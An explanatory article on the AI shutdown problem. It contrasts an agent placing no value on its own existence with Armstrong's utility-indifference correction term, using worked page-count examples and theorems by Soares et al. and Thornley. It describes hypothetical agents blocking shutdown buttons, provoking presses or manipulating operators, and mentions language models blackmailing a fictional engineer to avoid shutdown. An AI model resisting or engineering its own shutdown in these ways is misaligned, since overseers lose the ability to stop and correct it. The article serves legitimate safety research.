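# Not valuing one's own existence and utility indifference to shutdown: two different properties of an AI agent

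## What are the two kinds of indifference to shutdown?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that translates documents or writes software with little supervision. The people who run an agent need to be able to stop it, perhaps because they have found a fault in it or no longer want the work done. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for agents that are indifferent to shutdown, a phrase that now covers two properties. The first is that the agent places no value on its own continued existence. The second is that its designers have adjusted the numbers that represent its goals so that it expects to do exactly as well whether or not a shutdown command comes. An agent can have either property without the other, which is easy to miss because both are called indifference.

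### Expected utility

Both properties are easiest to state using expected utility theory, an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. Under the theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

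The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule of maximizing expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the same outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks them as before, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which choice is best, but adding an amount to only some outcomes can, and utility indifference relies on adding to only some.

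An agent is translating a long document. If it runs until evening, it finishes 100 pages. If its operators stop it at noon, it has finished 40, and nobody translates the rest. The operators send a shutdown command at noon with probability 0.5 and otherwise let the agent run until evening. Each finished page counts as one unit of utility. If the agent obeys any shutdown command, its expected utility at the start of the day is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, and a noon command means it finishes 60 fewer pages. The agent "prefers" the full day only in the sense that its utility function gives the full day a higher number.

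### Final and instrumental value

People value some things for their own sake and others as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to get what they need, and that may be good because it pleases them. Such answers eventually end at something that is good in itself, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from that. The article is about what really is good, but the same distinction applies to whatever an agent values, wisely or not. An agent places final value on whatever ends its own chain of answers, and instrumental value on whatever helps to bring that about.

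For the translating agent, finished pages have final value, while running through the afternoon has instrumental value because it would produce 60 pages. One way to tell the two apart is to suppose that a second program would take over at noon and finish the same 60 pages by evening. The first agent's running would then add no pages, so it would have no instrumental value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether continued operation is useful depends on comparing the consequences of continuing with those of stopping, and that continuing may have no advantage once the task is complete or another system takes over. If the agent also placed final value on its own running, a replacement would not make up for the loss of that value.

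### The shutdown problem

Shutdown is easy to engineer for a simple program. According to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the difficulty arises with agents capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling their shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents without a button. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to consider these options, since it can usually achieve more while it is running.

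The shutdown problem is to design a competent agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the command. The definition includes competence because an agent that never does anything poses no difficulty and is useless. Recent definitions differ on whether to include the requirement that the agent not cause shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests mid-task, defines the problem as building useful agents that do not resist shutdown, and does not mention agents that cause it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also requires that the agent not force the shutdown mechanism into action.

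Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, credits the philosopher Elliott Thornley with a version that also rules out both preventing and causing shutdown. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. That seems right for catastrophes, but an agent with something to gain from shutdown could still misbehave on purpose until somebody pressed the button, which is the worry behind the ban.

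Soares and colleagues studied shutdown as a small, tractable case of a wider property called corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it is disposed to tolerate or assist correction by its overseers, including shutdown, without deceiving them or undermining their means of correction. They set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent accepts correction. It at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
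2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any new agent that it builds must be corrigible too.

All four conditions concern an agent's conduct toward its overseers, not its attitude to its own ending. Anthropic uses "corrigible" in much the same way in the document describing the character it wants Claude, its AI model, to have. A corrigible Claude does not undermine legitimate efforts to adjust, retrain or shut down AI systems. It may still disagree openly and refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. An agent could satisfy all of this and still value its own existence a good deal.

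Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that never gives the agent an incentive to resist shutdown. They rejected the alternative of penalizing the agent by subtracting utility whenever it deceives someone or blocks the shutdown button. An agent that still stands to gain from resistance has an incentive to search for a form of resistance that the penalty doesn't cover, and they thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search would probably fail.

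They tried to build it from two parts. The normal utility, written U_N, is the utility function that the designers want the agent to pursue when no shutdown command has come. For the translating agent, it counts pages. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards proper shutdown once the command has come. Writing U_S is hard in its own right: an agent in the middle of a construction project could endanger people nearby if it let go of the heavy machinery at once. Soares and colleagues assumed that someone had already written it, and admitted that the assumption was unrealistic. The remaining task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that meets at least five requirements:

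1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is another program or machine that the agent builds or runs to do part of its work.)
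5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The requirements are narrower than the conditions of corrigibility. They deal with a single button, and none of them covers repairing it. They cover deception only as a way of preventing or causing a button press. Even so, Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five.

### Attitudinal indifference

Attitudinal indifference means placing no final value on one's own continued existence. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on survival, but that designers could make an artificial agent that places none on its own survival. Such an agent may still value survival as a means to something else.

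Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, gives the idea a formal statement. Let G measure how far the agent achieves its goal, and let U be its utility function. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is running. The agent is indifferent to its own continuation if, for every such pair,

$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

The left side is how much the agent values running, and the right side is how much its running contributes to the goal. If the two are always equal, the agent places no value on existing beyond that contribution.

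When the equation is applied to the translating agent, a "state" must include the results of the agent's running, so s is the day with 100 pages and s′ is the day with 40. If utility is the number of pages, both sides equal 60 and the agent satisfies the equation. If the agent also gets a bonus of 15 for still running in the evening, U(s) becomes 115 and the left side rises to 75. The right side stays at 60, so the agent no longer satisfies the equation. The difference of 15 is the final value the agent places on existing.

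The equation is a valid test only if G does not itself reward the agent's survival. An agent whose only goal was to keep running would have a U identical to its G, so it would pass the test despite being not at all indifferent to shutdown.

When nobody can work out the difference in G, Mao requires the agent to judge its own continuation by the same standards of evidence it applies to anything else, with no built-in bias toward staying on. The agent may conclude that it would do the job better than the available replacement, and act on that conclusion, provided it has not inflated the estimate. Mao also grants that language models trained on human ratings have no explicit utility function to put into the equation. For these models, the equation is a design target, and nobody can check it by reading off two numbers.

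Attitudinal indifference does not imply a lack of felt aversion to shutdown, or the reverse. The bonus of 15 is a number in a program, and an agent could have it without dreading anything. A creature could also dread its own ending and still give survival no weight of its own when it ranks outcomes. Bostrom objects to the term "AI drive" on similar grounds, because it suggests a felt tug that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that filing a tax return helps most people pursue most of their goals, yet nobody would normally call that a drive. The equation does not settle whether any AI system feels aversion to shutdown.

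An agent can also have a preference and not show it. Mao distinguishes a system that lacks any preference for its own continuation from one in which training has only suppressed the expression of that preference, without claiming that either system feels anything. Both might discuss their own replacement with the same calm. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, raises a related difficulty. One agent may keep itself running as a final goal and another purely as a means, and an observer who sees only their behavior cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone can open the translating agent's program and look for the 15, but researchers have to infer the preferences of a trained language model.

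### Utility indifference

Utility indifference adjusts an agent's utility function so that expected utility is the same whether or not a specified event occurs, here a shutdown command. To do this, the designers add an amount called a correction term to the shutdown utility.

This equality matters because the agent must neither prevent nor cause the command. If an agent expects more utility with a command than without one, it has an incentive to cause the command, and if it expects less, it has an incentive to prevent it. Soares and colleagues concluded that an agent may therefore need to be indifferent to whether anyone presses its button. The translating agent described so far places no value on its own existence, but it is far from indifferent in this sense, because its utility is 100 on a day without a command and 40 on a day with one.

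*Utility indifference*, an explanatory article on the AI alignment website Arbital, says the agent should consider it very good to have pursued its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and equally good to have shut down if somebody does. The article also requires that an agent able to rewrite its own code choose to keep the button and its effect. It treats meeting both requirements together as an unsolved problem.

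Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the technique with a scenario that does much to blur the two meanings. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Because it may one day defect, or turn against humanity, a guard sits with a finger on a detonator. Ordinarily this is weak protection, because an AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or the guard. If the AI were indifferent to whether the explosives went off, it would most likely skip that step, since a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, and the guard could still destroy it. Under these assumptions, Armstrong writes, the AI "counts getting blown up as an equal value to successfully defecting".

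To make an AI indifferent in the utility sense, its designers set the value of one outcome equal to the value of another and change nothing else in its utility function. The AI still values everything else it valued before, and it does not have to be indifferent to whether it exists. The event does not have to involve the AI's existence either. Armstrong's definition applies equally to a coin toss or the future value of the stock market, and an agent's indifference to a coin toss implies no attitude toward its own survival. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) also describes an "indifferent" agent, meaning one that has no motive to manipulate the process by which it acquires its values.

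Arbital's article begins with an agent that is indifferent only in the attitudinal sense. An advanced AI that makes paperclips will, by default, resist attempts to switch it off, even without an independent goal of survival, because it expects fewer paperclips if it stops. If "indifferent to shutdown" meant only that an agent had no wish to survive for its own sake, this AI would already qualify, and Armstrong's construction would be unnecessary.

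It is easy to confuse the two properties even with a formal definition. Discussing experiments in which language models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown, Mao asserts that an AI whose utility function gives no weight to its own survival would have no reason to blackmail or deceive anyone, or to resist being switched off, even as a means to some other end. A later example in the same paper is an AI whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. Mao allows that this AI may resist an unjustified shutdown, "not to preserve itself", but because its continued operation better serves the goal.

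Only the later statement fits the equation, which allows an agent to value its own running exactly as much as that running helps the goal. The earlier statement depends on an additional rule Mao proposes, which forbids the agent from treating its own existence as a variable when it plans. Mao concedes that a capable enough agent might get around the rule by reasoning about its existence under another name, such as "task continuity".

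## How can utilities be balanced so that a shutdown command costs the agent nothing?

Soares and colleagues began with the obvious way to make an agent accept shutdown, which is to reward it for shutting down. In their simplest model, the shutdown utility U_S is a fixed high number if the agent shuts down after a command and a lower number if it carries on. The combined function U equals U_N if no command comes and U_S if one does. After a command, the agent only needs shutting down to have the higher number. Before the command, the exact size of the reward matters because the agent can also compare it with what U_N would bring if no command came.

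### Why a fixed reward fails

Suppose the translating agent receives a reward of c for stopping at noon when its operators press the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, they press it with probability 0.5. It could spend part of the morning blocking the button, which costs 5 pages and cuts the probability to 0.1. It could also spend that time alarming the operators, which costs 5 pages too but raises the probability to 0.9. If nobody presses the button, the agent finishes 100 pages after leaving it alone and 95 after interfering. The expected utilities are:

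- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c
- Block the button: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × c
- Provoke a press: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × c

| Reward for stopping (c) | Leave alone | Block | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | **89.5** | 45.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 97.5 | **117.5** |

An agent that simply counts pages gets a reward of 40 if it is shut down at noon, because it has finished 40 pages by then, and it does best by blocking the shutdown button. If the reward for shutdown were 120, the agent would do best by scaring its operators into pressing the button.

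Soares and colleagues proved that both problems are general. By their Theorem 1, if an agent can make a command less likely by giving up some U_N, there is always a threshold for the shutdown reward below which it will do so. In the example, blocking gives the agent an extra 0.4 chance of getting 95 instead of c, but wastes 5 pages in the half of cases where no command would have come anyway. Blocking is worthwhile when 0.4 × (95 − c) is more than 0.5 × 5, or when c is below 88.75. By Theorem 2, there is also a threshold above which the agent will give up some U_N to make a command more likely. Here that threshold is 101.25.

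Any reward between 88.75 and 101.25 keeps this agent from blocking or provoking the shutdown command, but only because doing either loses it 5 pages. If it lost only 1 page, the safe range would shrink to between 97.75 and 100.25. As the loss approaches zero, the only safe reward is 100, which is what the agent can get if no command comes.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a gambler to show that none of this is special to shutdown. A coin flip that pays $100 or $10 is worth $55 on average. The gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 in return for a 75% chance of winning it, because the new bet is worth $70. But if heads and tails both pay $100, better odds on heads are worth nothing. Accepting $90 for tails to get a 75% chance of heads would lower the bet's value from $100 to $97.50.

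Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved related theorems that do not depend on a particular way of combining two utility functions. As Thorstad restates the first, an agent that prefers the outcomes it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed to those it expects if it is pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of what follows. Thorstad objects that this ignores what the agent could learn from a request to stop. If people urgently ask an agent to shut down, that is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about their wishes may also mind defying them. The objection has force for an agent that already cares about people or the harm they are warning of, but it does not help with an agent that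 only counts pages, and balancing utilities is appealing because it is supposed to work for that agent too.

### Armstrong's construction

To set the reward to exactly 100, a designer would have to know in advance how well the agent would do. Armstrong avoided this need in 2010 by building the calculation into the utility function.

The construction needs a random event, X, with two possible outcomes, 1 and 0. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a way to connect such an event to a shutdown button. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, and somewhere along the wire a random event either lets the signal through (X = 1) or blocks it (X = 0). The designers make a blocked signal extremely unlikely, so the button almost always works. They then change the agent's original utility function, u, into a new one, v, as follows:

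1. Take every possible world in which X takes place, where a "world" is a complete course of events. Put worlds in the same group if they have the same history up to X. Call one such group E.
2. Split E into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0.
3. Work out the average utility of each part, weighting each world by its probability. Call these averages U(E₁) and U(E₀).
4. Leave the utility of the worlds in E₀ as it was, along with that of any world where X never takes place. Shift every world ω in E₁ by the same amount:

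$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The average of v over E₁ is then U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), so the two parts of the group are now worth the same. Armstrong proved that an agent maximizing v makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that X = 1.

Suppose the translating agent has finished 40 pages by noon. If the shutdown signal fails, it reaches 100 by evening. If the signal gets through, the agent stops, and the operators either save all 40 pages (probability 0.75) or accidentally delete 20 of them (probability 0.25). The average after a shutdown is 35 pages, so each shutdown world gets an extra 65 units of utility. Saving all the pages is now worth 105 and losing some is worth 85, for an average of 100. The agent still ranks the careful shutdown 20 units above the careless one, because both went up by the same amount. After a slow morning, with 30 pages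 done by noon and 75 expected by evening, the worlds belong to a different group, whose adjusted average after shutdown is 75 instead of 100, so the agent still has a reason to work well in the morning.

An exchange under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why it matters that worlds are grouped by their history. A commenter argued that someone indifferent to dying tomorrow should buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it lost. They would then survive only in worlds where the ticket won, and dying would count as equally good. Armstrong replied that the ticket has already lost by the time X takes place. Every world with that history is a losing one, so the agent is compensated only with the value of having lost and survived. The commenter accepted this. But the reply depends on the exact grouping, and a coin example shows that the later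 version by Soares and colleagues is open to much the same trick.

Armstrong's method requires access to the utility function but little understanding of it. Another commenter thought this made the method pointless, since anyone who could read the function could check whether it ranked good outcomes above bad ones. Armstrong answered that knowing what a function is is completely different from knowing what it will lead to. That seems right, because a programmer can read every line of a chess program without knowing what moves it will play.

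This approach also has practical problems. Armstrong doubted that people could sort possible worlds into the right groups, and thought that leaving this to the AI was potentially dangerous. He also wanted X to be something the AI could not predict, like a quantum measurement. If the AI worked out beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, the formula would require averaging utility over a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

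### The correction term

People decide whether to press a real shutdown button, and an agent may be able to influence them. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to this case with a three-step model. The agent takes a first action, a₁, then makes an observation, o, that shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action, a₂. The probability of a press can depend on a₁, so the agent could use a₁ to block the button or to provoke someone into pressing it.

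Their combined utility function is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if there is no press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if there is a press} \end{cases}$$

where f is the correction term. To find f, they required the two cases to be equal in expectation after every possible first action:

$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] = E[U_S + f(a_1) \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

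The left side is the normal utility the agent can expect if it takes a₁ and nobody presses the button. Once the agent has taken a₁, f(a₁) is a fixed number, so it can come out of the expectation on the right. Rearranging gives

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The first part of f compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without a press, and the second cancels what it expects to get from the shutdown utility. Both are necessary. Suppose the translating agent expects 100 without a press, and U_S gives it 10 for stopping properly and 0 for carrying on. With only the compensation, a press would be worth 10 + 100 = 110, and the agent would want one. With only the cancellation, a press would be worth 10 − 10 = 0, and the agent would want to avoid it. With both parts, f = 100 − 10 = 90, so a press is worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as no press.

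The definition looks circular. To work out f, one has to know what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. But f(a₁) does not depend on a₂. After a press, it adds the same amount to every option the agent has left, so it cannot affect which option is best:

$$\underset{a_2}{\text{argmax}}\,\big[U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1)\big] = \underset{a_2}{\text{argmax}}\; U_S(a_1, o, a_2)$$

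"Argmax" means the action that makes the expression largest. One can therefore find the best second action from U_S alone and then use it to calculate f. The same equation proves Theorem 3, which states that an agent that observes a press acts exactly as a U_S maximizer would. After a press, the translating agent gets 10 + 90 = 100 for stopping and 0 + 90 = 90 for carrying on, so it stops. The compensation doesn't affect this choice because the agent gets it either way.

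### Why the agent leaves the button alone

The central result, Theorem 4, is that if one first action has a higher expected normal utility than another, given no press, the agent prefers it, regardless of how either action affects the probability of a press.

To prove it, let p be the probability of a press after a₁, and assume that it is neither 0 nor 1. The agent's expected utility is the average of the two cases:

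$$E[U; a_1] = (1-p)\,E[U \mid \text{no press}; a_1] + p\,E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

If there is no press, U is simply U_N:

$$E[U \mid \text{no press}; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$$

If there is a press, U is U_S plus the correction term:

$$E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + f(a_1)$$

Now replace f(a₁) with its definition:

$$E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

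The shutdown utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it disappears:

$$E[U \mid \text{press}; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$$

Both cases have the same value. Putting it into the first equation gives (1 − p) times that value plus p times that value, so p disappears as well:

$$E[U; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$$

For the translating agent, leaving the button alone is worth 100. After blocking it, the agent expects 95 pages without a press, so f falls to 95 − 10 = 85 and a press is worth 10 + 85 = 95. Blocking is therefore worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 95 = 95, and provoking a press is worth 95 for the same reason. The agent leaves the button alone, and would do so even if interfering lost it only a hundredth of a page. With a fixed reward of 100, leaving the button alone was also the best choice, but provoking a press was worth at most half a unit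 less, because the agent could lose 5 pages and still receive the full 100 after a press. The correction term prevents this by giving the agent only what it would have expected without a press, given the action it took.

The last line of the proof is also what an ordinary U_N agent would calculate if it were certain that nobody would press the button. This gives Theorem 5, which states that the indifferent agent chooses its first action exactly as that U_N agent would, and continues to behave like a U_N agent if nobody presses the button.

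The translating agent behaves this way without holding a false belief. It still assigns a probability of 0.5 to a press, but that probability no longer affects its choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this with a bet on a coin. An agent that receives the same reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has staked, will bet on tails at any odds. It does so without being sure of tails, because its bet only matters if tails comes up.

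Armstrong had considered giving the AI the false belief directly but saw two drawbacks. "The button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and planting false beliefs in a very capable AI could have unpredictable effects. He also noted that the direction of the adjustment matters. Adjusting the utility of the shutdown worlds to match the others makes an agent act as if shutdown were impossible. If the other worlds were adjusted instead, the agent would act as if shutdown were certain, so the translating agent would plan its whole day around stopping at noon.

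The agent acts as if no command will come, even when it knows that one will. Armstrong proved this for an agent about to switch from one utility function to another. This behavior has odd results. Suppose the translating agent can check its terminology now, for a gain of 10, or wait until the afternoon, when a better dictionary arrives, for a gain of 12. It waits, even if it is almost certain that the operators will stop it at noon and the checking will never happen. For the same reason, it will give up nothing to keep its shutdown mechanism working, as Soares and colleagues proved in Theorem 6.

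### A comparison with insurance

A homeowner with full fire insurance is in a similar position. Suppose a house and its land are worth $300,000 to the owner, and the land alone would be worth $80,000 after a fire. A policy that pays the difference, $220,000, leaves the owner exactly as well off after a fire as before. In this calculation, the $300,000 corresponds to the compensating part of the correction term, and the subtracted $80,000 corresponds to the cancelling part. If the policy paid more, the owner would have a reason to start a fire, and if it paid less, the owner would have a reason to spend money preventing one.

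The owner may still love the house. If part of the $300,000 reflects years of happy memories, the insurer has to pay for those too before the owner is indifferent to a fire, but the payment doesn't remove the attachment. Similarly, the correction term equalizes two totals without changing what the agent values in either. When the operators stop the translating agent at noon, 60 pages remain untranslated, and each is still a loss under U_N. The correction term only adds 90 units to the agent's shutdown utility.

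The comparison with insurance is imperfect because an insurer pays money that the owner can spend, while the agent's compensation exists only in the calculation it uses to choose its actions. It would be a mistake to think this compensation consoles the agent.

### Why the correction must keep up with events

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that wins the lottery. Its expected normal utility rises, so if the compensation for shutdown stays the same, the agent now has a reason to prevent shutdown. Similarly, an insurance policy written for a $300,000 house no longer fully covers the house if its value doubles.

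Suppose the designers of the translating agent calculate f = 90 when they build it and never change it, so that a press is always worth 100. During the morning the agent gets access to a faster computer and can now expect to translate 150 pages by evening. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 = 125, while blocking it, which still means translating 5 fewer pages, is worth 0.9 × 145 + 0.1 × 100 = 140.5, so the agent blocks the button. If instead part of the document turns out unreadable and the agent can expect only 60 pages, leaving the button alone is worth 80 and provoking a press is worth 95.5. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives such setbacks as the reason scaling two utility functions to match works only briefly.

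The designers therefore have to install the formula for f rather than a fixed number, and the agent has to apply it to its current prospects. With a prospect of 150 pages, f becomes 150 − 10 = 140, and with 60 it becomes 50. In both cases a press is again worth the same as no press. This complication does not show up in the three-step model because the agent acts only once before the button matters. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many actions and observations needs a compensating part and a cancelling part for every partial history, meaning every possible sequence of its actions and observations so far.

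Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out a multi-step version, in which an agent pursues one reward until a set time and a different one afterwards. At the changeover, the agent receives a correction equal to the most it could still have expected from the old reward, minus what it now expects from the new one. They proved that, with this correction, the agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new reward after it.

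Their example is a robot that works at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and it is penalized if a spot check finds a mistake. Later, at the bar, it earns a reward for every drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If the robot maximizes its total reward from both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband. Human staff check only 1% of customers, so it expects about 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it judges ages as well as it can. The correction cancels the benefit that the robot at the door would get from extra drink sales, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. At the bar, it still serves anyone who has one.

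An agent can keep its correction term up to date in two ways, and both have problems. One is to change the utility function whenever new information arrives. In the LessWrong discussion, Armstrong objected that someone could exploit an agent whose utility function keeps changing by selling it a series of trades that each look good at the time but together leave it worse off. A self-improving AI would probably remove the updating for that reason. It might also avoid learning certain facts to control what its utility function became.

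The other way is to write a single function at the start that already specifies the correction for every situation. *Indifference utility functions* gives such a function, basing the compensation on the utility the agent could have expected if someone had pressed the button but the change of goals had failed. Because this function never changes, the agent does not object to its own future corrections, but it can foresee them. According to Arbital's article, if the agent does something that would make a later shutdown disastrous, it expects the correction to rise by enough to make up for the disaster. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) mentions a similar proposal by Holtman from 2020, which adds a term to cancel the expected effect of changing an agent's goals.

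## Why would an agent that does not value its own existence still resist shutdown?

An agent can satisfy Mao's equation and still have a strong reason to resist shutdown. The translating agent without the bonus of 15 for running in the evening is an example. A shutdown at noon leaves 40 pages translated instead of 100, and that difference alone can make blocking the button worthwhile.

### When does blocking the button pay?

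In the earlier comparison, someone could still press the button after the agent blocked it. Suppose now that blocking always works but means 5 fewer pages. Leaving the button alone is still worth 70 pages and blocking it is worth 95, so the agent blocks it, even though its calculation includes no value for survival.

The calculation assumes that nobody carries on with the work after a shutdown. Suppose instead that a second program takes over at noon and brings the total to Y pages by evening. Leaving the button alone is then worth

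$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times Y = 50 + \frac{Y}{2}$$

The agent blocks the button only if 95 is more than this, which requires Y to be below 90. So it accepts a replacement that would reach 92 pages and resists one that would reach 85.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let p be the probability of a command and k the number of pages that blocking costs. The agent blocks the button when

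$$p\,(100 - Y) > k$$

The left side is the number of pages the agent expects to lose to a command, and the right side is the number it must give up to prevent one. In the two cases that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies, a finished task and a system that can take over the work, the agent loses no pages to a command, so it has no reason to block one. A low chance of a command can have the same effect. If the operators stop the agent on only one day in twenty and nobody replaces it, it expects to lose 0.05 × 60 = 3 pages, while blocking the button would use up 5. But the agent will block the button if it finds a way to do so that uses up fewer than 3.

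Attitudinal indifference does have an effect, and the bonus of 15 shows how large it is. The table gives the expected utility of each choice when the probability of a shutdown command is 0.5 and blocking it means 5 fewer pages.

| Total pages after a shutdown (Y) | No bonus: leave alone | No bonus: block | Bonus of 15: leave alone | Bonus of 15: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | **95** | 77.5 | **110** |
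| 85 | 92.5 | **95** | 100 | **110** |
| 100 | **100** | 95 | 107.5 | **110** |
| 110 | **105** | 95 | **112.5** | 110 |

With the bonus, the agent blocks the button whenever Y is below 105, so it resists even a replacement that would finish the whole document. Without the bonus, the threshold is 90. Removing the final value that the agent places on running therefore changes its behavior only when Y is between 90 and 105, and it still resists when Y is below 90.

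The agent without the bonus can also have an incentive to cause its own shutdown. If shutdown would let a better program bring the total to 120 pages, and the agent could guarantee a button press by giving up 5 pages, then causing the press would yield 115 pages, compared with 110 for leaving the button alone. Causing the press would violate the other requirement of the shutdown problem, that the agent not cause the shutdown command.

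### Instrumental convergence

The translating agent is an example of a problem described in an older argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the example of a robot with the goal of playing good chess. It cannot play if somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

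Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is one of them, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. But Bostrom adds that a software agent that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

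*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that even a robot "completely indifferent between life and death" must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal. It quotes co-author Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The paper was answering some critics who had said that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

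The thesis infers that an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it, but this may not hold if the usefulness doesn't justify what the agent would have to give up or risk. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would tend to make. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or offer more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its own survival.

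This counts against predicting resistance from an agent whose goals we don't know. It matters less when we know the goal and the situation, because we can then compare what the agent would gain and lose by resisting. Continued running is useful to the translating agent because a shutdown command would reduce its expected output by 30 pages, and it is worth pursuing because preventing the command would reduce that output by only 5.

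### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's first theorem turns this kind of comparison into a general result. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Preventing lowers the probability of a press and causing raises it, but neither changes anything else. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions, which are easier to state using the word "prospect" for a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

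1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other prospects are available.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
5. It looks ahead, predicting what it would do at the next step and judging its present options accordingly.
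6. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens.

Because the agent looks ahead, it sees each of its three actions as a gamble between the outcome with a button press and the outcome without one. If it prefers the outcome without a press, it prevents the press, because the third condition leads it to choose the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely. If it prefers the outcome with a press, it tries to cause one. If tampering were free and always worked, the translating agent would expect 100 pages from preventing a press, 70 from leaving the button alone and 40 from causing a press.

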